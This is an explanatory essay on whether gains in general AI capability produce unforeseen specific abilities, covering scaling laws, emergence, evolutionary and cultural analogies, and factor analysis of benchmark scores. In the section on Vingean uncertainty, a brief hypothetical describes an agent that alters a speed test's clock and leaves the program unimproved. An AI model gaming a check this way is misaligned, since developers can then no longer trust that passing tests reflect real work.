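# Whether general capabilities in AI systems unlock unpredictable downstream capabilities

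## General abilities, specific abilities and what counts as unpredictable

General-purpose AI systems learn patterns from very large collections of data and can carry out many kinds of task, from summarising a report to writing software. The most prominent are large language models, which read and produce text. Their developers work mainly on broad abilities such as reasoning, coding and sustained independent work. Progress on these also changes what the models can do on narrower tasks, including some that nobody trained them for or thought to test. Researchers disagree about how well anyone can predict these narrower changes. The disagreement matters because some of the tasks are dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks.

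### How developers make and test a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model, split into tokens (words or parts of words). At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of one gives an error of zero. The model's loss is the average error over the text.

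Developers don't write rules of grammar or arithmetic into the model. They find out what it can do by trying it after training, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains in a guide to the subject. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that internet text is the product of human thinking, such as arguments, calculations and recalled facts. A program that gets better at predicting this text gets better at modelling the thinking that produced it, which helps explain why such simple training produces broad skills.

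Pretraining produces a base model that has learned a great deal but follows instructions poorly. All later training is called post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 experts, developers usually train the model further on chosen examples, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check. In the second case, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem, a program tests the result, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the method, says that it "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". This is close to true by definition for any single attempt, but it leaves open whether a rare success, once training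 has made it common, can help the model produce something it never produced before.

Developers then connect the model to software that lets it browse the web, run programs or keep notes, which can produce an agent that works for long stretches with little supervision. So the same model can show very different abilities in different settings. A system's capability is what it can do when it is set up and prompted well, which may be much more than what it usually does.

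Developers mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ in their safeguards, covers dozens of tests in seven areas, from cybersecurity to honesty under pressure. One test measured the model's ability to run influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a harmful level of ability. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test looked saturated, meaning that top models score too near the maximum to be told apart.

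Kearns gives further reasons to distinguish a test score from the capability it is meant to measure. The questions may have leaked into the training data, the official answers may be wrong, and changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can change the score.

### Why a smooth fall in loss hides the abilities

Loss is the one quantity in this process that developers can forecast fairly well. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Formulas of this kind go by the name of scaling laws, and theirs is still the most widely used form:

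L(N, D) = A + B/N^a + C/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term, A, is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because text is partly random. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the extra error from limited training text, and it shrinks as D grows. The constants B, C, a and b have to be found by experiment.

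The constants in the original paper were substantially wrong, because the fitting procedure had stopped too early and the paper rounded the results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and obtained A = 1.8172, B = 482.01, a = 0.3478, C = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The original values for C and b were 410.7 and about 0.28. The original constants implied that the best use of a given amount of computing power is to train on about 70 tokens of text per parameter, while the corrected constants imply about 20. For Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to check their findings, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms come to 1.817, 0.081 and 0.075, for a loss of about 1.97. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the text would take about a hundred times the computing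 power and lower the loss to about 1.89. The typical probability given to the right next token would rise from roughly 14% to 15%.

It would be easy to conclude from this that a hundredfold increase buys almost nothing. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, drew attention to why that is wrong, and their paper, written at Anthropic, is the source of the contrast between predictable loss and surprising abilities. Their main example was three-digit addition in GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. At 13 billion the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. Put those last two sizes into the formula, with the same 300 billion tokens for each, and the difference in loss is about 0.09. (This is only a rough guide, since Hoffmann and colleagues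 fitted the formula to other models.)

Ganguli and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that any one task is a "tiny slice" of everything a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly, much as daily weather varies more than a seasonal average. Suppose, hypothetically, that one token in 100,000 depends on adding three-digit numbers, and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to almost nothing. The average loss falls by about 0.00005. The standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues give for the floor A alone is 0.03, about 600 times larger, so a model could learn to add without a visible change in the loss curve.

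The other two examples are weaker evidence of sudden jumps. DeepMind's Gopher models went from under 30% to 60% on a broad test of knowledge and language, but the larger model was more than forty times the size of the smaller one, so steady improvement between those sizes could have produced the same two scores. Google's program-writing models went from 6% to 13% of solutions correct when their size doubled, which is an improvement but hardly a jump. Whether such "emergent" abilities are really sudden is a separate dispute.

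*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of what underlies the smooth loss curve. The researchers tracked the loss on individual tokens in their contexts over more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stays level, drops over a short stretch of training and then levels off again. These drops have similar shapes but come at different times, many early and progressively fewer later, and they add up to the smooth total. The same smooth curve is therefore compatible with many different orders of learning, although the study does not show that abilities arrive in steps, because a token is not an ability.

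The order in which models acquire abilities appears to be partly predictable. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed 91 small tasks through the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others chained simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. Chained tasks mostly appeared after their components, and the order of appearance was similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The team could also predict much of the learning curve of a chained task they had held back. This is good evidence against the idea that loss falls smoothly while individual abilities develop without any order. However, the prediction relied on the curves of related tasks in the same model, and someone had to have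 already specified the held-back task.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, whatever their size. But the relationship between loss and ability varies widely between tasks, and ability sometimes gets worse as loss falls, so the relationship has to be measured for each task.

The loss forecast has limits too. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's errors grow the further it extrapolates beyond the computing power of the models used to fit it. A more basic limit is that the formula covers only pretraining, while gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing time when the model is in use, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

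### General and downstream capability

A general capability is an ability that helps with many different tasks. A downstream capability is a specific ability, such as finding a flaw in software, that depends on more general ones.

A program might copy a user's name into a space in memory with room for 64 characters without checking how long the name is. To find this security flaw, a model has to read the code well enough to notice the copying step, and reason that a user could enter a longer name, which would spill into neighbouring memory. It should then test this by entering a name of 500 characters and seeing whether the program crashes. A model that fixes ordinary bugs also reads code, reasons about it and runs tests. A developer who trains it to fix bugs better therefore improves all the abilities it needs to find security flaws, whether or not anyone at the company has security in mind.

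The division is relative. Reading code is general compared with finding memory flaws, and specific compared with reading.

### Four ways to be unpredicted

People can mean at least four things when they call an ability "unpredictable", and much of the argument over the word comes from confusing these meanings.

An ability may be unpredictable because nobody thought of it. Clear examples are hard to give, since any ability people discuss has already been identified, but Ganguli and colleagues came close. They asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a use for which nobody had designed them. This ability had grown with model size without anyone looking for it, and the largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program built for the purpose.

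Or people may have predicted the ability but got the date wrong. Predicting the date depends on economics as well as science. Someone could know exactly what a model of a given size will be able to do and still get the date wrong by years because they misjudged how soon a company would pay to build one.

A third possibility is that forecasters know which ability to look for and how large the next model will be, but the model performs far better or worse than they expected. For example, anyone who extrapolated in a straight line from the small GPT-3 models' results on three-digit addition would have underestimated the largest model.

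Finally, the ability may be present but unnoticed because testers have not found how to bring it out. CSET's example is the discovery that asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematics with no further training. *Unexpected capabilities*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), explains that testing can prove an ability exists with a single success but cannot prove it is absent, even after a hundred failures. A hundred failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 3% on attempts of the same kind, and they put no limit on the success rate with a better prompt or a new tool.

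Evidence for one of these kinds of unpredictability is not evidence for the others. If researchers show that scores on a known benchmark follow a smooth curve, errors about size become less likely for that benchmark, but tasks that nobody listed are no easier to predict. A prompt that reveals a new ability a year after a model's release shows that testers missed something, not that training produced a jump. CSET reports that researchers who made forecasts in 2021 badly underestimated the scores language models would reach on certain tasks by 2022. That could be an error about dates, if the forecasters misjudged the spending, or about size, if they misjudged what the spending would buy. It cannot have been a failure to think of the ability, because they already knew the tasks.

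### The argument in steps

The claim that general progress brings unforeseen abilities rests on a short argument:

1. Many tasks share inputs, such as reading code or reasoning through several steps.
2. Training raises those inputs.
3. The set of tasks that use them is open-ended.
4. So some of the gains will be on tasks where nobody foresaw them.

Models that do well on one task tend to do well on others, but this is weaker evidence for the first premise than it looks. Kearns found that the main factor behind such scores appears to be little more than a proxy for model size. If larger models are better at everything, scores will rise together even on tasks that have nothing in common. A proper test would change one thing at a time, for example by training a model only on fixing bugs and checking whether it gets better at finding flaws but not at writing poetry.

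To test the second premise, researchers need to measure the general ability separately, before and after training, on questions the model cannot have seen. Higher scores on old questions could come from memorization. If the gain disappears when someone rewords the problems, training has raised the score without improving the general ability.

The third premise is the hardest to test, because nobody can count an open-ended set. Developers could list everything they tested before release, then record each ability users later report that matches nothing on the list. If such reports dwindled as the lists grew longer, that would be evidence against the premise.

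Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires the assumption that forecasters cannot cover an open-ended set of abilities with broad categories. Whether they can depends largely on how specifically they have to describe an ability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became skilled at writing software exploits although, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had not trained it on security tasks. The forecast "models will get better at hacking" would have covered that case, but predicting which attacks it could carry out, and how reliably, would have been much harder. The argument also concerns abilities that nobody thought of or noticed. It gives no reason to expect errors about when gains will come or how large they will be, and the unforeseen gains could all be trivial. To test the conclusion, forecasters would have to list specific abilities,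 with dates and levels, before training begins, and someone would have to keep searching the finished model for abilities missing from the list.

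## The argument from human intelligence, and the case against it

The oldest reason to expect AI systems to gain unforeseen abilities is the history of our species. Natural selection favoured people who could find food, avoid predators and get along with one another. People with much the same brains later worked out quantum mechanics and walked on the Moon. If selection for a few tasks produced such wide abilities, training an AI system on some tasks might too.

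### From survival to spaceflight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued along these lines for many years. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", or steering events towards preferred outcomes in many fields without wasting computation. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applies the point to AI in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), writing that humanity did not have to kill off its worst rocket engineers for many generations before it could reach the Moon.

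MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Yudkowsky, proposes that AI capabilities will generalise as human ones did because a fairly simple core of reasoning explains why minds work at all. A false belief leads to failed predictions whatever the subject, so pressure to predict well in one field tends to produce habits of thought that also work in others. The essay compares this to driving, where nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. That is an easy case, since colour has nothing to do with driving. Tracking antelope and designing a rocket have much less in common, and the argument depends on the same core of reasoning working for both.

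The human case proves that selection for some tasks can produce abilities far outside them, but it is little evidence of how often this happens. Natural selection has shaped millions of species, and only one has built rockets. Only a species with unusually broad abilities could ask how often such abilities evolve, so it would always have itself as an example, however rare such species were.

Soares also expects the change to be abrupt, a "sharp left turn" at which a system begins to work well far outside its training. The evidence offered is that humans broke sharply with the trend for other animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. But modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and nobody flew in a balloon until 1783. Brains had changed little in the meantime, so they can't explain the timing. Yudkowsky's answer is that the whole episode was brief by the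 standards of natural selection, which is true. It still matters to a forecaster whether the burst came from a change in the brain or from knowledge that people had been piling up for millennia, because observers can watch knowledge accumulate. Soares mentions the possibility that culture explains the human advantage and declines to argue the point. (Both writers use the human example mainly to warn that a system's goals may not carry over along with its abilities, which is a separate claim.)

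The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a less direct route in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, part of a reading guide to the book, explains his distinction between direct reach, which is what a system can do with its existing abilities, and indirect reach, which is what it could do after using those abilities to acquire others. For example, people cannot fly, but they can build aircraft. *Superintelligence 8*, another part of the guide, describes a system that uses its strength in AI research to build its own social skills. A test showing that such a system is bad at persuasion today would be a poor guide to its ability in a month. However, building a new ability takes time, computing power or other people's help, which gives developers a chance to notice.

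### Predicting that a chess program will win

People often conflate the human example with a different argument from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge wanted to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, explains why: anyone who could predict exactly what a cleverer agent would do would be that clever too.

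Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a much stronger player than its programmers. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play as well by making those moves, so the programmers could not have known them in advance. Suppose a spectator sees 20 legal moves at each of Deep Blue's turns and gives each a probability of 5%. Over 40 turns, the spectator gives the sequence Deep Blue actually plays a probability of 1 in 20^40, or about 1 in 10^52. Yet the same spectator can be 99% sure that Deep Blue will beat an amateur.

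Arbital explains how both can be reasonable with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which chooses each move at random using the spectator's own probabilities for Deep Blue's next move. The spectator therefore has the same expectations about either program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, it has probably found something good that the spectator missed, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The spectator is confident in Deep Blue because they know it picks moves that lead to a win, and the probabilities for single moves don't include that information.

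A system doesn't need much intelligence for its results to be easier to predict than its actions. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that this is true of a room thermostat. Anyone can predict tomorrow's temperature in the room, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people come in.

Deep Blue's surprises were all chess moves. Its programmers could not foresee its play, but they had no reason to think it might learn an unrelated skill such as French. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, makes a similar point: a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. So Vinge's argument is a reason to expect unforeseen means to a known end in an area where the system is already strong, but not a reason to expect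 a new kind of ability.

The boundary is less clear for AI agents, because an agent can act on whatever its computer is connected to. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a program finish a speed test faster. The agent might improve the program, or it might alter the clock the test uses. To alter the clock, it must already have been able to find and edit it. This could still look like a new ability to the developer, who did not foresee that the agent would use an existing one here.

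### Culture, tools and services

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is the best-known opponent of Yudkowsky's account. The two debated it at length on a shared blog, starting in late 2008. Hanson attributes human success largely to culture. Once people could reliably copy one another's methods, useful discoveries no longer died with the discoverer. A rocket engineer relies on calculus, metallurgy and fuel chemistry that other people developed. A child with an identical brain who grew up without language or teachers would make little progress in building rockets.

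Hanson also thinks a capable mind is a large collection of tools, each useful for some purposes, with no simple core that could be improved to raise every ability. If so, abilities should grow through many modest contributions from many people and firms. Yudkowsky describes a related position, which he tentatively attributes to Hanson, that no single AI system would matter much compared with an economy of more than seven billion people.

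Culture can't be the whole explanation, though. Chimpanzees that grow up in human homes don't learn calculus, so a brain has to be able to absorb a culture before it can benefit from it. Bostrom credits humans with an unusual ability both to think abstractly and to accumulate information over generations. The dispute is over how much each contributes.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, notes that whatever learning procedure humans inherit must fit in their genes, which makes it much smaller than 100 megabytes. This supports Yudkowsky's view, because a compact inheritance evidently allows a great range of abilities. It also supports Hanson's, because natural selection had no opportunity to encode engineering in the genes, so people must learn it from experience and from one another. The size limit makes it less plausible that people are born with a separate mental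 tool for every subject.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, turned the idea of separate tools into a theory of advanced AI in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He imagined a large collection of AI services, each built for a bounded task such as translation or protein design. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could do anything a single general agent could do, although no individual service could. Companies already work somewhat like this. An aircraft maker can design, build, finance and sell an airliner, although none of its employees can do all four.

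In Drexler's theory, a collection of AI services can be competent at many tasks without being a single general mind. New abilities would also be easier to track, since someone has to order a new service or connect existing ones. But if the collection can build new services on request, nobody can list in advance everything it will be able to do.

### Is anything generally intelligent?

Another objection is that a model that does well in a hundred subjects may simply have had a great deal of practice in each. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in a 2019 paper that a system's skill at a task depends heavily on its built-in knowledge and how much it has practiced. He therefore measures intelligence by "skill-acquisition efficiency", the rate at which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that differ from those it has met. If two programs each solve 90% of some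 class of puzzle, one after seeing ten examples and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first learns far better and is more likely to do well when the puzzles change.

This is a good reason not to infer untrained abilities from a long list of high scores, but it is less reassuring about danger. A model that can break into a hospital's network is just as dangerous to the hospital even if it needed ten million examples to learn how.

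Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, went further in *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, published on 15 December 2025. He said that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human intelligence only seems general to humans. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, his main example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because human memory cannot hold enough possible sequences of moves.

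Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines (idealised computers that can carry out any computation), so they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis found it more telling that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and the 747.

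The appeal to Turing machines is weak because an ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and it can't do anything interesting until someone supplies a program. We also can't infer which untrained tasks a system can do this year from what it could learn with unlimited time and data. Hassabis's historical point is better, but it repeats the evolutionary argument, so Hanson's reply about culture applies to it too. Hassabis also wasn't claiming that existing systems had human breadth, and in January called them "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

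LeCun and three co-authors then set out the full sceptical case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that humans can handle only a tiny sliver of all possible problems because their memory, time and attention are limited. They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. For instance, suppose a learner has seen 0, 1, 0, 1 and must guess the next digit. Half of all possible sequences that begin this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so averaged over all of them, no method beats a coin toss.

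The theorem is correct, but it matters little here because the tasks people care about are not a random sample of all possible patterns. They come from a world with one set of physical laws, and they often involve the same programming languages. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure and can do harm when they compete for a model's capacity. The question is then how much structure real tasks share, which researchers can investigate without settling what "general" means.

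The paper recommends building specialist systems. Its leading example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes and that a general-purpose model would struggle to match. But a system can be dangerous without being the best at anything. The sceptics also agree with those who expect surprises that testing skills one by one won't work. The paper calls the space of possible skills "effectively unbounded" and recommends measuring how quickly a system learns instead.

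### How well the analogies fit language models

Like natural selection, pretraining rewards a single result and produces many abilities that nobody singled out, such as GPT-3's three-digit addition.

But language models, unlike early humans, learn from aerospace textbooks. When a model explains how the stages of a rocket separate, its explanation is close to what its training text contains, even if no developer thought about rockets. Much of the breadth of these models therefore differs from the leap in the evolutionary argument. A person who takes in 30,000 words a day for 30 years receives about 330 million words. Chinchilla's training text was several thousand times as long, so Chollet's warning about practice fully applies.

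If culture is what makes humans capable, as Hanson argues, a system trained on much of the written record should become competent in many fields at once, even without a simple core of reasoning. The breadth of language models therefore fits Hanson's account at least as well as it fits Yudkowsky's.

The theories differ more over what happens beyond the written record. *AGI Ruin* argued that words expose only the surface of human thought, and that training a powerful system entirely by imitating them would be hard and probably impossible. Developers have since stopped relying on imitation alone. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards favours any answer that passes the check, even if no human has ever written it down. Language models have now settled mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades, so they are not limited to what existing culture contains. But mathematics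 is one of the subjects in which developers train their models most heavily, so these results don't show the strength in fields far from training that the evolutionary argument predicts.

Evolution and training also differ in what they can pass on. Natural selection could not write a parent's knowledge of plants into a child's genes, so it had to favour brains that learn. Training adjusts a model's parameters directly on the material, which leaves room for many separate solutions and little need for a general one. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in *AGI Ruin* but gave it little weight, arguing that human evolution was the only known case in which such a process had produced general intelligence. Training does still put some pressure on models to generalise. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens for every parameter, far too many to store word for word, so it had to learn regularities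 that held across many texts.

Drexler's picture has fared worse as a description of products, since one model now translates, writes software and answers medical questions. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that many such models are still specialised internally, because they send each input to specialised subsets of their parameters. But developers usually train those subsets together without assigning them subjects, so these models lack the list of services that would have made Drexler's version easy to inspect.

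LeCun's technical case against language models can be checked more directly. If a model makes a fatal error at each token with probability e, and errors are independent, the chance of n tokens without one is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand and an output of 10,000 tokens, that chance is about 1 in 22,000. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that no error can be repaired, whereas an agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and fix the fault.

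An experiment could distinguish between these theories better than analogies can. Developers could remove one subject, such as organic chemistry, from a model's training text and then test whether the model can work out the subject's basic results from physics, general chemistry and a set of laboratory measurements. Success would favour a shared core of reasoning, and failure would favour culture and separate tools. Removing the subject completely would be hard, because traces of organic chemistry also appear in texts such as patents, cookbooks and product labels.

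## Whether one shared ability lies behind many test scores

If a single reasoning ability supported everything a model can do, models that score well on one test should also score well on unrelated tests. They mostly do, and researchers have used methods from the study of human intelligence to measure how closely the scores are correlated. But differences in model size alone could produce the same pattern, so researchers have also trained models on one subject and tested them on others.

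### Finding one dimension in many scores

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or g, contributed to all the scores (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Psychologists have since used two related methods to look for such a factor.

Factor analysis assumes that each score is a hidden factor multiplied by a weight for that test, plus a remainder specific to the test. The analyst looks for the weights that best reproduce the correlations between tests. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from one test-taker to another, without assuming anything about hidden causes. That sum is the first component, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

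Here are invented scores for four models on three tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Images | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 30 | 40 | −1.8 |
| Q | 40 | 40 | 30 | −1.3 |
| R | 60 | 80 | 50 | 1.0 |
| S | 80 | 70 | 80 | 2.1 |

The analyst first rescales each column to the same average and spread, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are further apart. The first component has weights of 0.61 for mathematics, 0.57 for coding and 0.56 for images, and accounts for 86% of the variation. The last column alone is enough to reconstruct the rest of the table fairly well. The second component accounts for another 12% and is roughly the coding score minus the image score. It separates Q and R, which are relatively good at coding, from P and S.

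### What real scores look like

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* did the same with real models and benchmarks created since 2023. The first component accounted for about half the variance, similar to the 40–60% psychologists usually find in people. All its weights were positive and most were similar in size. They included 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions, 0.23 for fixing real software bugs and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems.

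The second component was much smaller, and barely larger than random numbers would produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had a reputation for concentrating on coding and agents. This is why the title refers to "Claudiness".

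Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Models that rank high on a coding test therefore tend to rank high on a mathematics test too.

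Epoch AI turns this agreement into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The difficulty is that most models have taken only some of the tests, and a score of 60% on an easy test may mean less than 20% on a hard one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together, with one formula:

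score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose α is 1 for two tests, and a model scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. On the curve, a score of 73% means the model's capability is one unit above the test's difficulty, and 27% means it is one unit below, so the hard test is two units harder than the easy one. A second model has taken only the hard test and scored 50%. It is therefore one unit more capable than the first model, and we can predict a score of 88% on the easy test. Real scores don't fit this neatly, so a computer adjusts all the estimates until the predicted scores are as close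 as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark.

The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch AI now sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation. That is a good result for one number per model, but the errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues accept that capability isn't really one number, and say they chose the simplest formula to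 see whether it would be informative.

### The deep world and the contingent world

Epoch AI offers two explanations of why one dimension captures so much of the variation in test scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are independent and each takes separate work to improve, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

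In the deep world, a model would improve even at tasks its developer had never heard of, so it could gain unforeseen abilities. In the contingent world, it would improve only at tasks somebody had worked on.

We can't tell from correlations whether one shared ability lies behind the scores. Suppose P, Q, R and S in the table above are successive models from one company. The company may have found a way to improve reasoning, which raised every score. Or it may have had separate teams for mathematics, coding and images, and given all three more money over time. Either history could produce exactly the same table, with the same first component.

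Other theories fall in between. Krakauer describes Thomson's 1916 theory, in which each test draws on a sample of many small, independent abilities. Suppose there are 100 of these and each test uses 50 at random. Two tests will share about 25, so the correlation between them will be about 25/50, or 0.5. Every pair of tests will be positively correlated even though no general ability exists. If this is right, training on one task would help with others only to the extent that they use the same abilities. Another theory, mutualism, holds that abilities start out separate and help one another grow, as reading helps someone learn history.

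Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic focused on coding agents, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, although they might spend this way even if training in one area helped greatly in others.

### Why the correlations are probably too high

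Release dates cause the largest distortion. Suppose P and Q came out in 2023, and R and S in 2025. In the invented table, the coding and image tests rank P and Q in opposite orders, and they do the same for R and S. Across all four models, the correlation between the two tests is still 0.65, because the later pair is better at both. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so disagreement between tests is more likely to show.

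Selective testing adds to this, because a developer that publishes only its model's good results makes the model look equally strong everywhere. Epoch AI reduces the problem by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish bad scores as well as good ones.

Missing data is another problem. For its component analysis, Epoch AI filled each missing score with the average from the five models whose other scores were most similar. This assumes that models with similar scores on some tests will have similar scores on the rest, which is close to what the analysis is meant to test. Filling gaps this way probably makes the first component look somewhat larger than it is.

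To look for changes over time, Krakauer analysed scores on four benchmarks separately for each release period. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. Models may have become more specialised, but the first group had only eight models and the second only four, so one unusual model could have produced much of the drop.

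Other researchers have tried to remove a common cause of the scores and examine what remains. Kearns built a model in which a system's size influences several abilities, which determine its scores along with measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new estimates predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit better than those of an existing scaling-law method. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* similarly corrects for the base model, since systems built on the same base model will resemble each other whatever their developers do later.

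Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, removed a different cause, unequal practice. They trained each of 61 models separately on practice questions for each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 models to test. This training raised how often two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order from about 76% to about 88%. After it, the first component accounted for 86% of the variance.

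This is the best statistical evidence for something like a deep world, but it has two weaknesses. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so the one remaining dimension could again mostly reflect size. The close agreement also appeared only after the models were trained on each task. Perhaps models have a general ability to learn but still need training in each subject before they are good at it. If so, a stronger general ability would not by itself give them skills they weren't trained in.

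### More dimensions, and a scale without fixed distances

No single ranking can fit both people and AI models. Most people find certain visual puzzles easy that many models fail, but do no better than chance on graduate-level science questions that many models answer well. In 2026 researchers fitted a version of the index with four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agent tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a single scale did. However, only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs gave different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. So there is more than one dimension, but nobody knows yet what the others are.

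People also disagree about whether distances on the ECI mean anything. Epoch AI calls the scale linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these equal steps come from the curve in the formula. With α at 1, an improvement from 27% to 50% counts as much as one from 73% to 88%. Other curves fit the scores about as well and would give different distances.

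The essay concedes that a different curve would give much the same overall picture. Its more serious objection is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. A steady rise in the index might therefore reflect either steady progress or uneven progress measured by tests whose range changed along with it. The formula distinguishes these cases only under the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape.

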